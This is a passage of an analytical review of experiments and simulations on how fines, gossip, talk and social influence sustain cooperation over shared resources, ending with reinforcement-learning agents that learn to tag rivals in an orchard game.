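Gossip alone added only about 3 points. Most of its apparent benefit came from limiting the damage from punishment, because players with both options were less inclined to pay to punish. In two rounds of a later game without gossip or punishment, players who had been able to gossip trusted others more and returned 40 percent of what others entrusted to them, compared with 32 percent for players who had not. Four rounds also left little time for punishment to produce gains, and it had begun to affect contributions in the last two.

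Gossip can mislead too. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, point out that earlier studies often compared gossip with having no information about reputations, so their results could not separate the effect of gossip from that of reputation. In their experiment, gossip mostly reduced cooperation, and it increased cooperation only when people gossiped to help the listener. A false rumour about a rival's catch can damage the reputation of a fisher who shows restraint as easily as that of one who overfishes.

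### Punishment that states the norm

Bochet and colleagues let players talk before they decided. In *Punish and Voice* (2013), Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues combined messages with punishment. Twelve groups of four played 30 rounds in each version of the experiment. The versions differed only in rounds 11 to 20, when players could punish, send the others a message stating how many tokens one should contribute and why, or do both, depending on the version.

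| | Message only | Punishment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Average contribution, rounds 16–20 | 9.9 | 10.7 | 14.5 |
| Average contribution, rounds 21–30 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 9.1 |

Players who could do both gave out 0.16 punishment points on average, compared with 1.24 for players who could only punish. In rounds 11 to 20, they earned 31 percent more after subtracting the costs of punishment.

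Contributions started about 2 tokens lower in the groups that could only punish, possibly by chance. Compared with each version's own starting level, contributions rose by 6.2 tokens with both tools, 4.4 with punishment alone and 1.6 with messages alone. By this measure, the combination's lead over punishment alone is 1.8 tokens instead of 3.8. The difference in how much players punished is harder to explain by the starting levels.

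Andrighetto and colleagues explain the result by how prominent a norm is in people's minds. Players learn what the norm is from messages, and learn that it matters from punishment. In the groups with messages alone, people broke the norm without consequence and others stopped following it. An agent-based model built on this idea produced a similar pattern, but its agents are designed to follow norms more closely when they see messages and enforcement, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible.

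Sanctions may also help cooperation spread between people who never meet. Bond (2019), in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, reanalysed a game in which players met two new partners in each of six rounds. For each extra unit a partner gave, a player gave 0.11 to 0.16 units more in the next round, whether or not punishment was possible. When spending 1 unit on punishment took 3 units from the person punished, Bond also found that players gave 0.08 units more for each extra unit given by someone three steps away in the chain of partners.

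That last figure is too large for a simple chain of influence. If each step passes on at most 0.16 of a change, three steps pass on at most 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.004. Bond's evidence that one person influences the next is therefore much stronger than the evidence that punishment extends the chain.

### Why talk might make sanctions work

Talk seems to do more than help people find the best plan. Ostrom describes a test in which Robert Moir told players in a common-pool game which joint strategy would earn the group most. Their use of the resource changed only in the next round. An earlier public goods experiment by Isaac, McCue and Plott gave the same result. The numbers-only groups at Brown, who could signal their plans but not explain or promise anything, did no better than silent groups.

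Promises seem to matter more than discussing strategy. About a quarter of the substantive messages in the Brown chat rooms discussed strategy, and most of the rest were commitments or encouragement. Of the 32 students who met face to face and could not punish, 25 still contributed everything in the last round, when breaking their word could no longer have consequences in the game. A cleaner test would compare groups that can discuss the best plan but not make promises with groups that can only exchange promises.

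An agreement also gives punishers a standard. Without one, a player who contributes 12 tokens may look generous to someone who gives 8 and selfish to someone who gives 20. If agreed standards explain the benefit, talk should reduce the punishment of generous players in particular. Bochet and colleagues found that 22 percent of punishments in groups without talk hit people who had contributed more than average, and communication did not appear to reduce such punishment. The small amount of punishment in Andrighetto and colleagues' combined groups is stronger evidence that agreed standards matter. Researchers could test this explanation by giving every group the same conversation and then randomly telling some of them what the others had agreed to contribute.

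Talk might also help punishers coordinate, as Alsobay and colleagues suggest. The Brown experiment comes close to testing this. In one version, before anyone contributed, players could type in the reductions they might later impose. They contributed and earned about the same as groups with punishment alone. But these numbers served as threats, which the rules forbade in the chat rooms and face-to-face meetings. A test of coordination would have to show punishers one another's planned penalties after the contributions are known, and let them revise the penalties before they take effect.

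Ostrom adds that when players noticed someone had overused the resource, they scolded the culprit in the next discussion, even though they did not know who it was. "Talk alone" therefore includes an informal sanction, just as a fine includes disapproval.

### When a fine weakens a norm

Sanctions and social influence can also work against each other. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

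| Late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. Deterrence theory can explain why a small fine has no effect, but not why a fine would increase the offence while everything else stays the same, so something besides the fine must have changed.

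Suppose a parent comes late if the benefit g exceeds the fine F plus s, the value the parent places on avoiding guilt, disapproval or some unknown consequence. Before the fine, a parent was late if g > s. If the fine lowers s to s′, a parent is late if g > F + s′. Lateness therefore rises if

F + s′ < s.

A parent who started coming late because of the fine must have valued whatever had held them back before at more than 10 shekels. The formula also predicts a further increase if the centre removes the fine and s′ stays low. The increase from 16.4 to 18.7 was not statistically significant, but Gneezy and Rustichini found a significant one when they repeated the experiment in ten centres (*The Second Day-Care Center Study*, 2005). Families who had often been late before the fine showed the largest increases.

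Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not say what would happen if they were late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. From the fine, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Another explanation, which economists call crowding out, is that the fine turned a favour into a service with a price. At the time a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the fine was close to the market price. A centre could test the two explanations by announcing that lateness would have no serious consequences, without charging a fine. If lateness rose as much as it did with the fine, the information would be enough to explain the rise.

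Later survey experiments did not reproduce the effect. When online respondents imagined being parents at such a centre, those facing a fine said they would be late less often, and they returned to their earlier answers when the fine was removed. There was little sign that the fine made them care less about social reasons for being on time. But these surveys are weak evidence about what parents do, because respondents can say they would be on time without having to leave work early. The two day-care experiments are better evidence on behaviour, though they cover one kind of small fine in one kind of institution.

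On the lake, a user gains 6 tons from overuse. Suppose neighbours' disapproval deters a user as much as losing 8 tons would, which is enough to prevent overuse. The village then sets a fine of 3 tons, and people come to see the fine as settling the matter, so disapproval deters them only as much as losing 2 tons would. The total deterrent falls to 5 tons, and users gain by overusing the lake. A fine of 7 tons would prevent overuse even without any disapproval. Gneezy and Rustichini likewise suppose that a very large fine would have stopped parents from arriving late.

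The effect of a fine may also depend on who profits from it. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that paying outsiders to punish made the people they punished contribute less to others, apparently because punishment no longer clearly expresses a shared norm when the punisher gains from it. Groups did not foresee this and responded by paying for severe punishment, which reduced their own welfare. The day-care fines went to the owner, and the teachers who stayed late received nothing extra. Becker argued that fines are inexpensive because the money only changes hands, but this transfer has a drawback. If a fishing village shares the fines among the people who impose them, offenders may conclude that their neighbours want the money.

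A fine is more likely to strengthen a norm if users have agreed on the rule, the fine comes with a statement of what people should do, and the punishers do not profit. Evidence for the first condition comes from Ostrom's voting groups, for the second from Andrighetto and colleagues' message-senders, and for the third from Alam and Rai's experiment. No experiment described here varied all three together. *Persuasive communication, financial incentives, and social norms* (2024), a review of how the tools interact, concludes that combining them can help or harm over time.

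### Social comparison and financial incentives in the field

Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly compare these tools by pooling separate trials. Magnus Bergquist and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses in *Field Interventions for Climate Change Mitigation Behaviors* (2023). Scientific American reports that financial incentives and social pressure changed behaviour more than education or feedback. The average programme shifted behaviour by 7 percentage points, but the 32 large programmes, each with more than 9,000 participants, averaged about 2 points. Large programmes tend to reach people who did not ask to take part, and to use less direct means such as mailed reports.

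Later reviews make it less certain which approach ranks highest. Khanna and colleagues found in 2025 that financial incentives had the largest average effect on household energy use. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials examining social comparison* (Hoppen, Cuno and colleagues, 2025) pooled 79 trials on climate, health, performance and service, with about 1.36 million participants. Social comparison had an effect of 0.17 standard deviations compared with no programme and 0.23 compared with other active programmes, measured an average of 3.7 months afterwards. These effects are small, but larger than the near-zero estimate for social comparison that Hardaker and colleagues reached after correcting for publication bias.

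Hardaker and colleagues conclude that incentives are a more promising focus for climate policy than behavioural programmes alone. But all 91 studies in their data left out financial incentives, so the data can't be used to rank the two. Before correction, the programmes had an effect of 0.28 standard deviations when participants had signed up and 0.04 when they had not. The smaller figure is probably more relevant to a fishery, because people who overfish are unlikely to sign up for advice on restraint.

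Stern (2020), in *A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action*, objects to judging influence by its effect when used alone. Stern argues that other research shows behavioural measures can do much more when combined with measures that remove practical barriers. This agrees with the laboratory results on combined tools, and it means that a ranking of separate tools may be a poor guide for a community that can use several at once.

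These rankings are weak evidence about fines for overuse. A financial incentive in this literature can be a payment for saving energy, which does not imply wrongdoing. The reviews also compare programmes that different organisations ran among different people, so a difference between incentives and social comparison may reflect where each was tried.

### Free talk among equals

In most of the experiments, players paid to punish but could talk for free. The Brown students paid 25 cents for each dollar they took away, while Wu and colleagues' players could gossip and Masclet and colleagues' players could express disapproval at no charge. Comparing net earnings therefore favours social influence over punishment.

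The gain from talk is sometimes larger than a realistic charge for people's time. Face-to-face talk raised earnings at Brown by 2.92 experimental dollars per player per round, or 3.80 real dollars over ten rounds. The meeting took five minutes, so a player's time would have to be worth more than about 45 dollars an hour to cancel the gain. Ostrom reports a version of the common-pool game in which players had to pay to hold a discussion. They reached about 80 percent of the best yield, compared with 34 percent without talk and 99 percent with free talk before every round. These players only had to pay a set sum, whereas fishers have to arrange meetings, settle old quarrels and persuade people who would rather stay away.

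Players in the chat room were anonymous to one another, so they had no reputation to protect outside the game. Students who met face to face contributed more, perhaps because their conversation was richer, or because they did not want to look dishonest to people they might run into later on a campus of about 5,800 undergraduates. Kopelman and colleagues cite an experiment in which email worked as well as meeting in person for simple tasks but worse for complex ones, which suggests that the medium also matters.

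The groups were also small, with three to eight members, and the players had equal standing. In a village, the most influential person may own the largest boat, employ some of the others or use the resource most. That person's approval can matter more than a stranger's, and their disapproval can carry a material threat. None of these experiments varied the speaker's status or lasted long enough for players to earn status over years.

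## Simulated resource users: monitors, leaders and influencers

Status and long acquaintance are hard to create in a laboratory but easy to program. In an agent-based model, researchers can make one simulated user more persuasive than the rest, run the group for hundreds of rounds, then change a single rule and run it again. But agents do only what their rules allow, so the results apply to a real fishery only if the model's assumptions resemble how real fishers behave.

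### Three ways to govern the same population

Crabtree and colleagues compared neighbours who monitor one another, a leader whom people fear, and influential individuals who persuade those around them. All three versions use the same game. At each of 500 steps, an agent can pay 1 penny into a pool, which doubles and goes to all agents in equal shares. The population starts with four types of agent:

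| Type | Pays into the pool | Punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always | No |
| Always defect | Never, even after a fine | No |
| Monitor | Always | Fines one defector a step, at a cost of 0.5 pennies |
| Reluctant cooperator | After a fine, but may go back to defecting | No |

Monitors start fining at step 50. The basic fine in the main comparison is 6 pennies, but agents with fewer than 10 pennies pay a quarter of that, and agents with 60 or more pay 125 percent. The fines go into the pool. An agent whose savings fall below zero drops out, and the newcomer who takes its place cooperates or defects depending on whether cooperators or defectors hold more wealth in total. The researchers ran each combination of settings 50 times.

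Mutual monitoring uses only these rules. The leadership version adds a rule that reluctant cooperators never defect again after paying one fine. Crabtree and colleagues describe this as a leader who "sets the tone" through fear of reprisal, although the model contains no leader.

In the influencing version, the program compares the average wealth of cooperating and defecting agents. If the cooperators are richer, one reluctant cooperator who is defecting becomes an influencer. The influencer has a set probability of persuading each neighbour within a set distance to cooperate.

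Under monitoring alone, defectors did best until the fines began. After that, the outcome depended on the size of the fine. With a fine of 4 pennies, the agents who always cooperate took until about step 350 to overtake the defectors. With a fine of 6 they were doing well by step 200, and with a fine of 10 cooperators ended up with almost all the wealth.

In the leadership version, cooperation came to dominate whether defectors had a 40 or a 90 percent chance of being sanctioned. The richest agents at the end were the reluctant cooperators, who had saved up as defectors before they began cooperating. In the influencing version, the probability of persuasion mattered more than its range. When influencers succeeded 90 percent of the time, reluctant defectors were gone by about step 100. When they succeeded half the time, some defectors reappeared from about step 300.

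Both leadership and influencing left cooperators with a larger share of the wealth than monitoring alone did. Influencing did almost as well as leadership, but its results varied more between runs. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that influencing one's neighbours can be as effective in the long run as despotic leadership.

### How much the influencers owe to the fines

The influencing version keeps the monitors and their fines, so the model includes no test of influence without sanctions. Influence could not arise without fines under the model's rules, because everyone gets the same share of the pool and defectors keep the penny that cooperators pay in. Defectors would gain 1 penny more than cooperators at every step, so cooperators would never become the richer group and no influencer would appear.

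Influencers in this model spread the news that cooperators earn more, and cooperators earn more because monitors fine defectors. This helps, since a penalty deters only people who know about it, but it publicizes sanctions more than it offers an alternative to them. Crabtree and colleagues write that punishment of defection is "always key". The Santa Fe Institute made a stronger claim for the influence of others when it announced the study, suggesting that it can be almost as effective as passing a law.

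A fair test would need four versions of the simulation: no tools, monitors only, influencers only, and both. The influencers would also need some other reason to start, such as the example of a neighbouring village with more fish. *Simulating Irrational Human Behavior to Prevent Resource Depletion* comes closer to this test. It simulates a village with an energy shortage after a generator breaks down, where villagers can police and persuade one another. The researchers had hoped to find conditions in which the villagers would start regulating themselves, but cooperation failed unless the researchers appointed a villager to point out transgressors regularly.

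The main comparison is also set up to favour influence, with a 90 percent chance of persuasion and the larger of the two main distances. Monitors give something up each time they punish, whereas leaders and influencers give up nothing to lead or persuade, and nobody resents the leader. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that real despots cause resentment and that people may leave or rebel.

Their results depend heavily on how much cooperation pays. When the pool grew by half instead of doubling, defectors won at every fine from 4 to 10 pennies, probably because contributors and monitors need more cooperation to break even. Leaving aside the fines, a contributor breaks even if half the population contributes to a pool that doubles, but two thirds must contribute if the pool grows by half. In that case, a monitor who also spends 0.5 pennies on punishing breaks even only if everyone contributes,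 which leaves nobody to punish. The researchers found that defection rebounds when monitors run out of money and disappear.

The sliding scale of fines also weakens deterrence among the poor. A defector gains 1 penny a step. One with fewer than 10 pennies is fined only 1.5 pennies, so monitors would have to catch it in two steps out of three to cancel the gain. One with 60 pennies or more is fined 7.5, so catching it in 14 percent of steps is enough. The scale spares people who can't afford a large fine, but poor defectors have little to fear until few other defectors remain and monitors can turn to them more often.

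Crabtree and colleagues call their simulation a common-pool resource game, but like the public goods game it has no stock to deplete, so fifty steps of unpunished defection do no lasting damage. In a lake fishery, a leader or an influencer who arrives after the fish are gone has nothing left to protect. Variation between runs also matters more there. Crabtree and colleagues see it as a possible advantage of influencing, but a village has only one lake and could get a bad outcome even if the average over 50 runs is high.

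### Norms that protect a living stock

Models in which the resource grows and shrinks are older than the influencer simulation. Sethi and Somanathan (1996), in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, divided users into defectors, who overuse the resource; cooperators, who show restraint; and enforcers, who also show restraint but punish every defector at some loss to themselves. Behaviour that earns more than average spreads over time, as in the models of copying successful neighbours, but here the assumption applies to a whole population.

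When almost everybody shows restraint, a defector does worse than the others if

e × D > (h − l) × (A − w).

Here e is the number of enforcers and D is the damage each one inflicts on an overuser. The overuser works h hours and a restrained user l hours. An hour of harvesting brings in A, and an hour of other work brings in w. Suppose an overuser fishes 40 hours a week and a restrained user 20, and fishing brings in $15 an hour while other work pays $10. The overuser then earns an extra $100 a week. If each enforcer does $10 of damage a week, the village needs more than ten of them to make overuse unprofitable.

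If a new road raises the price of fish so that an hour brings in $20, overuse is worth $200 and the village needs more than 20 enforcers. Earnings from fishing have risen by a third, but the number of enforcers required has doubled. Better nets have the same effect. Contact with the outside world can also reduce D, because exclusion from village festivals hurts less when people have somewhere else to go. Higher wages elsewhere reduce the number of enforcers needed, but Sethi and Somanathan note that wages have often risen later than prices.

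A population of defectors is always stable in this model, because a lone enforcer loses a great deal by punishing so many defectors. A temporary shock can therefore destroy a norm permanently. Even if the road closes and the price of fish returns to its old level, nobody has a reason to start enforcing again once the enforcers have given up.

Sethi and Somanathan assume a minimum viable stock, below which the resource dies out even if people stop harvesting. When the norm breaks down, the stock shrinks but survives if harvesting stops being worthwhile before the stock falls below that minimum. Otherwise, the resource can go extinct.

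Their historical example is the forests of Kumaun in northern India, where villages had regulated their own use of nearby woods. The colonial government took over large areas between 1911 and 1917. After protests and fires, it opened the less valuable oak forests to all residents of Kumaun in 1925. Villagers could now legally cut wood in areas that had belonged to others, local sanctions lost their force, and deforestation reached an unprecedented rate within five years.

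The episode fits the model, but ordinary economics also predicts overuse when a government opens a forest to everyone. The model's more distinctive prediction is that a norm stays broken after the original conditions return, and testing it would require a case where outsiders came and then left. Communities may also respond to a failing norm by creating councils or hiring guards, which Sethi and Somanathan say their model does not allow for.

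### Refusing to help people who overuse

Enforcers in that model give up some of their own payoff to punish. Tavoni, Schlüter and Levin (2011), in *The survival of the conformist*, replaced them with users who refuse to help. Fifty users draw water from a shared underground reservoir to irrigate their crops. Those who follow the norm of restraint lend one another machinery and help take the harvest to market. They deny this help to anyone who takes too much, which is an informal sanction with material effects.

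The penalty grows with the share of users who follow the norm, so a small group of followers can hardly hurt anyone. With the numbers in the main example, the penalty reaches only 6 percent of its maximum when 40 percent of users follow the norm, 36 percent when half do, and 87 percent when 70 percent do.

This produces three possible outcomes. If few users follow the norm at the start, it disappears and everyone overuses the water. If most follow it and violators take only slightly more than they should, everyone ends up following it. The model's parameter values imply that full compliance is stable only if violators put less than about twice the permitted effort into extraction. With larger violations, the two kinds of user can coexist. As more users follow the norm, the reservoir fills, so violators earn more but also face stronger ostracism. Norm-followers spread until these two effects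 balance.

The model avoids second-order free riding because people lose nothing by withholding help. Sethi and Somanathan doubted that this is realistic, because someone who refuses to deal with a neighbour also loses whatever they would have gained from that neighbour. A farmer who will not lend a tractor to an overuser, for example, may be unable to borrow the overuser's truck at harvest time.

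Sugiarto, Chung and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of cooperation in a coupled socio-ecological system*, compared ostracism with voluntary enforcement, in which some users choose to punish violators directly. The two mechanisms behaved similarly when simulated users had many contacts, but when they had few, enforcement could produce continuing oscillation that ostracism did not. In theory, a loosely connected community that relies on volunteers to punish violators may therefore swing between order and disorder.

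Groups can also exclude people before they join. In *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014) used a public goods model and found that cooperation could not last when anyone was free to join a group, but could when every existing member had to approve a newcomer. A fishing cooperative can apply such a rule to new licences, but not to a family that has fished the lake for generations.

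In Tavoni and colleagues' model, social pressure always discourages overuse. Pressure to do what most people do, by contrast, can encourage either restraint or overuse, depending on the initial mix of behaviours. The review *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* found this pattern in models of forests, coral reefs and climate change. In one of the reviewed models, norms favouring restraint were so strong that people harvested at suboptimal levels.

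### Good years, bad years and the timing of fines

Rain and fish stocks vary from year to year. To study how this variation affects a cooperative norm, Schlüter, Tavoni and Levin (2014), in *Robustness of norm-driven cooperation in the commons to environmental variability*, turned the reservoir model into a simulation of individual users. Users meet in random pairs, and the one who is worse off may copy the other.

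Small fluctuations in the water supply could destroy cooperation that survived under a constant supply. Violators gain most in a wet year, so a few norm-followers switch. With fewer followers, ostracism is weaker, so more people switch in the next wet year. After a slow decline, the norm collapses quickly, and the resource collapses too.

Large fluctuations, by contrast, made cooperation more stable, because they reduce the average amount of water in the reservoir, and therefore everyone's income, while the penalty for violating the norm stays the same. A steady shortage had a similar effect. When the average inflow fell from 50 units to 20 or less, some cooperation survived from any starting point, with about 60 percent of users following the norm. When it rose to 55, violators generally took over.

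The benefit of scarcity depends on Schlüter and colleagues' assumption, which they did not vary, that the penalty is independent of the amount of water. But if neighbours punish a violator by refusing to take the harvest to market, the violator loses less in a year when there is little to sell. The penalty would then shrink along with the gain from overuse, and scarcity might not help the norm.

The results are also sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Reducing the maximum penalty by less than 3 percent moved some communities with large violations from coexistence to complete overuse, however many norm-followers they started with. Nobody can measure a village's disapproval that precisely, so the existence of a tipping point is a more useful result than its position.

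Schlüter and colleagues compare their findings with field evidence, which only partly matches them. They observed farmers in Uzbekistan taking as much water as they could when supplies were uncertain. The farmers did this to insure against a shortage, whereas the simulated users copy neighbours who did well in wet years. A study of rivers shared between countries found more cooperation where rainfall and runoff varied more, but treaties became less likely when the variation was very large. In the model, by contrast, very large variation protects cooperation.

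The published version, *Robustness of norm-driven cooperation in the commons* (2016), adds a second community that shares some of the water through leakage. Cooperation in one community can then destabilise the other. This would follow if water saved by one community flows to the other, where the greater abundance makes overuse more profitable.

Sanctions may matter most when the resource is plentiful, if that is when violators gain most. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) compares fines applied when the resource is abundant with fines applied when it is scarce. The simulated users play a two-person prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs depend on the state of the resource. Cooperation restores the resource, and defection depletes it.

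When the fine applied while the resource was abundant and exceeded the gain from exploiting a cooperator, the population could settle at full cooperation with a full stock. It still collapsed if it started with too few cooperators or too little stock. Fines applied when the resource was scarce led to cycles or to partial cooperation with a very poor resource. Cao and colleagues conclude that authorities should impose penalties while conditions are still good.

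Much of this result follows from how the fines work. The fine for scarcity falls to zero as the stock fills up, so when the stock is full and everyone else cooperates, a defector gains and pays nothing. The fine for abundance falls to zero as the stock empties, so it cannot help a depleted resource recover. A fine that applied at every stock level and always exceeded the gain from defection would avoid both problems. The comparison is more useful for a group that can afford enforcement only some of the time. On the lake, such a group would do better to send out its patrol boat when there are 100 tons of fish than to wait until there are 20.

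Weak enforcement can also cause cycles even when the rules do not change. In *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons*, users cooperate more when the resource is depleted and less as it recovers. With little punishment, few inspections and a moderate growth rate, the resource keeps swinging between depletion and abundance. The outcome depends on punishment strength multiplied by inspection rate, as in simple deterrence theory. Villagers in such a cycle might think their norm had recovered when people were only responding to the shortage.

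### When the most visible users are not typical

Ostracism and imitation both depend on users knowing what others do. On a lake with 23 boats, 20 fishers might watch only the other three, whose captains everyone knows. If those three captains overfish and everybody else holds back, 87 percent of the boats are restrained, but each of the 20 sees only overfishing. Network researchers call this a majority illusion.

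Schrama, Tilman and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Majority illusion drives the spontaneous emergence of alternative states*, studied how the majority illusion affects a shared resource. Simulated users choose high or low effort based on the state of the resource and what they expect others to do. They form these expectations by observing their contacts, and a few users have most of the contacts.

In 100 runs, the resource stock first moved towards the level that fully informed users would have maintained. About 65 percent of the runs then ended with a larger stock than that, and about 35 percent with a smaller one. The outcome depended on what the best-connected users happened to be doing when high and low effort gave about equal returns. Once a pattern had formed among them, it persisted.

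Surprisingly, the other users held back and the resource flourished when the prominent users took a lot, but the others took more and the resource declined when the prominent users showed restraint.

This happens because the model's payoffs reward going against the majority. Overuse brings a higher payoff when the resource is plentiful and others hold back, and restraint does when the resource is depleted and others overuse it. Many people respond in the opposite way. Half the students whom Fischbacher and colleagues tested gave more when others gave more. In a village full of such people, the captains' restraint would spread. Schrama and colleagues also suggest in their discussion that prominent users who cooperate could strengthen a norm, but visible restraint had the opposite effect in their simulations. Whether a prominent good example helps or harms depends on how people respond to it,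 and the model assumes that response.

The remedy depends less on this assumption. The split disappeared in networks where no users were much better connected than others. It also disappeared when the best-connected users had a correspondingly large effect on the resource, because their behaviour then gave a fair picture of total use. A village could get the same result by publishing the total catch or making the catches of the largest boats the most visible. Schrama and colleagues advise against exploiting the illusion when it happens to protect the resource, since people who discover the deception may stop trusting the authorities.

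### What the models take from data

Most of these simulations borrow their structure from observation and their numbers from the modellers' judgement.

| Model | Taken from observation | Chosen by the modellers | Comparison with real behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crabtree and colleagues | Experiments in which reminders of punishment made people cooperate more | Mix of agents, fine, multiplier, effect of a leader, chance of persuasion | Examples only, such as donations of masks during the pandemic |
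| Sethi and Somanathan | Kinds of sanction that communities use | How behaviour spreads, how much sanctions hurt | History of the Kumaun forests |
| Tavoni and colleagues | Reasons that Danish fishers follow rules | Strength and shape of ostracism, water supply | None |
| Schlüter and colleagues | Same as Tavoni and colleagues | Same, plus fluctuations in supply | Irrigation in Uzbekistan, treaties on shared rivers |
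| Andrighetto and colleagues | Design of their own experiment | Weight on norms and on self-interest, chance of forgetting | Contributions and punishment in the experiment |

According to the SES Library, a collection of models of people and ecosystems, Sethi and Somanathan's article gives no parameter values with which to replicate its finding. The library's version of the model therefore searches for values that produce each outcome. This is acceptable for a theory about which outcomes are possible, but a particular village couldn't use such a model to work out how many enforcers it needs.

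A few modellers start from experiments. *Cooperation Is Not Enough* (Schill, Wijermans and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent-based model built to reproduce patterns from laboratory groups that had shared a common-pool resource. Groups that cooperated did not always manage the resource sustainably, as some overused it and others took less than it could have supplied.

Most of the other models leave out this kind of failure because they define a cooperator as someone who takes the right amount. Real users first have to find out what that amount is. If five fishers agree to take 12 tons each and keep their word, they still take 60 tons from a lake that can replace only 50. Neither fines nor social pressure would help them, since both would enforce the wrong limit. Schill and colleagues conclude that groups also need ecological knowledge and ways to deal with uncertainty.

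van Klingeren (2022), in *Using player types to understand cooperative behaviour under economic and sociocultural heterogeneity*, used agent-based models to replicate experiments with 344 people from Britain and the Netherlands and 144 from India. The experiments varied whether group members differed economically and culturally. The combination of both differences reduced cooperation when participants saw the situation as unfair. The populations in the other models differ in strategy, and sometimes in wealth or number of contacts, but their agents have no sense of fairness that a rule could offend.

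Checking a simulation against an experiment is better than not checking it, but different rules can produce the same pattern, so the match Andrighetto and colleagues found does not establish that their model's rules are correct. A stricter test would be to fix a model's rules using one set of groups and then predict what new groups will do, as Alsobay and colleagues did with statistical models. If a simulation of influencers predicted which villages would avoid depleting their fish, its assumptions would deserve much more trust.

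### Users who work out their own strategies

Another way to rely less on assumed behaviour is to let simulated users learn what works. *Sustainability is possible despite greed* (von der Osten, Kirley and Miller, 2017) extends Sethi and Somanathan's model in this way and leaves out the sanctions. Each user sees the state of the resource and the group's total effort, decides how much effort to put into harvesting, and learns from a signal that combines personal profit with the health of the resource.

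The researchers deliberately made the task difficult, with only about 7 percent of the possible effort choices both profitable and sustainable. The users still learned to harvest close to the best level for the group, even when the signal gave more weight to profit than to sustainability. When the signal reflected profit alone, they depleted the resource. They also overused it when profit margins were too high, much as higher prices undermine the norm in Sethi and Somanathan's model.

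This is a hopeful result for groups that cannot afford enforcement, but it depends on some concern for the resource, which the researchers built into the simulation. That concern plays the same part as the inner motive in Madeo and Mocenni's model. The simulation shows that a moderate amount would be enough under its conditions, but not where the concern would come from or whether it would survive if less scrupulous neighbours earned more.

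Sanctions can also emerge without anyone programming them. In *Self-organized institutions in evolutionary dynamical-systems game* (2025), players repeatedly choose whether to harvest from a resource that regrows. Their decisions depend on the state of the resource and on what the other players have done, and their decision rules evolve. They cannot fine or exclude anyone, but they come to detect selfish harvesting and punish it by harvesting more themselves. Norms develop that distinguish cooperative, selfish and punitive harvesting, although all three involve the same physical act.

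The players and the resource then settle into regular cycles. The researchers regard these norms and rules of punishment as institutions because they persist without any outside authority. Extra harvesting is a crude sanction, however, because it degrades the resource for every user, including those who did nothing wrong. On a lake with slow-growing fish, a single round could do more damage than the original offence.

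## Reinforcement-learning agents that sanction or influence one another

The harvesters in von der Osten and colleagues' simulation found their own strategies, but each chose only how much effort to put in. Since 2017, AI researchers have also studied shared resources in small game worlds, where they use reinforcement learning to train agents that must learn to walk, pick and aim as well. An agent starts out acting at random, and nobody tells it the rules. It sees part of the game as an image, chooses an action such as stepping forward, and sometimes receives a reward, such as one point for eating an apple. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's neural network so that it more often chooses actions that have led to reward.

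Agents in these worlds have no single action for restraint. An agent overuses an orchard through hundreds of small steps, and the harm appears long after it eats the apples. Agents typically discount the future by 1 percent a step, so an apple 100 steps away is worth 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01. The other agents are learning at the same time, so a habit that earned high rewards early in training may stop doing so once they change their own habits. Researchers call such games sequential social dilemmas.

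### Tagging rivals out of the game

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie et al., 2017), agents pick apples from a shared orchard in episodes of 1,000 steps. An empty spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10 percent chance of regrowing its apple at each step. With one or two apples nearby the chance is 1 percent, and with none the spot stays empty until the next episode. Taking one apple from a full patch therefore does little damage, but the patch is gone for the rest of the episode once an agent eats the last apple.

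Agents can also fire a beam that tags another agent and removes it from the game for 25 steps. Tagging doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the tagged agent misses the chance to eat, and the agent that fired loses a little time.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, ate what they came across and left plenty of apples. They then became good at finding apples and permanently stripped the orchard by the middle of an episode. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. From about episode 1,500, they began to learn that tagging a rival left more apples for themselves. They tagged more often, and their total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, the agents used the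 orchard much less sustainably.

The recovery came from having fewer agents picking. Twelve agents have a total of 12,000 steps in an episode, and each tag removes 25 of them, so 120 tags would remove a quarter of the group's harvesting time. The remaining agents could then pick greedily without emptying the orchard.

Tagging looks like a sanction, but it lacks the essential feature of being imposed for something the target did. Perolat and colleagues counted tags without sorting them by what the target had been doing. The agents tagged others to keep apples for themselves, so they had reason to tag even an agent that had left the last apple on a tree.

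The agents also had an incentive to compete. Perolat and colleagues compared how agents that tagged and agents that did not fared late in training. Taggers earned more no matter how many others tagged, but the group's average harvest was highest when seven agents did not tag. Human groups tend to punish too little because of second-order free riding, whereas these agents tagged too much because it earned them more.

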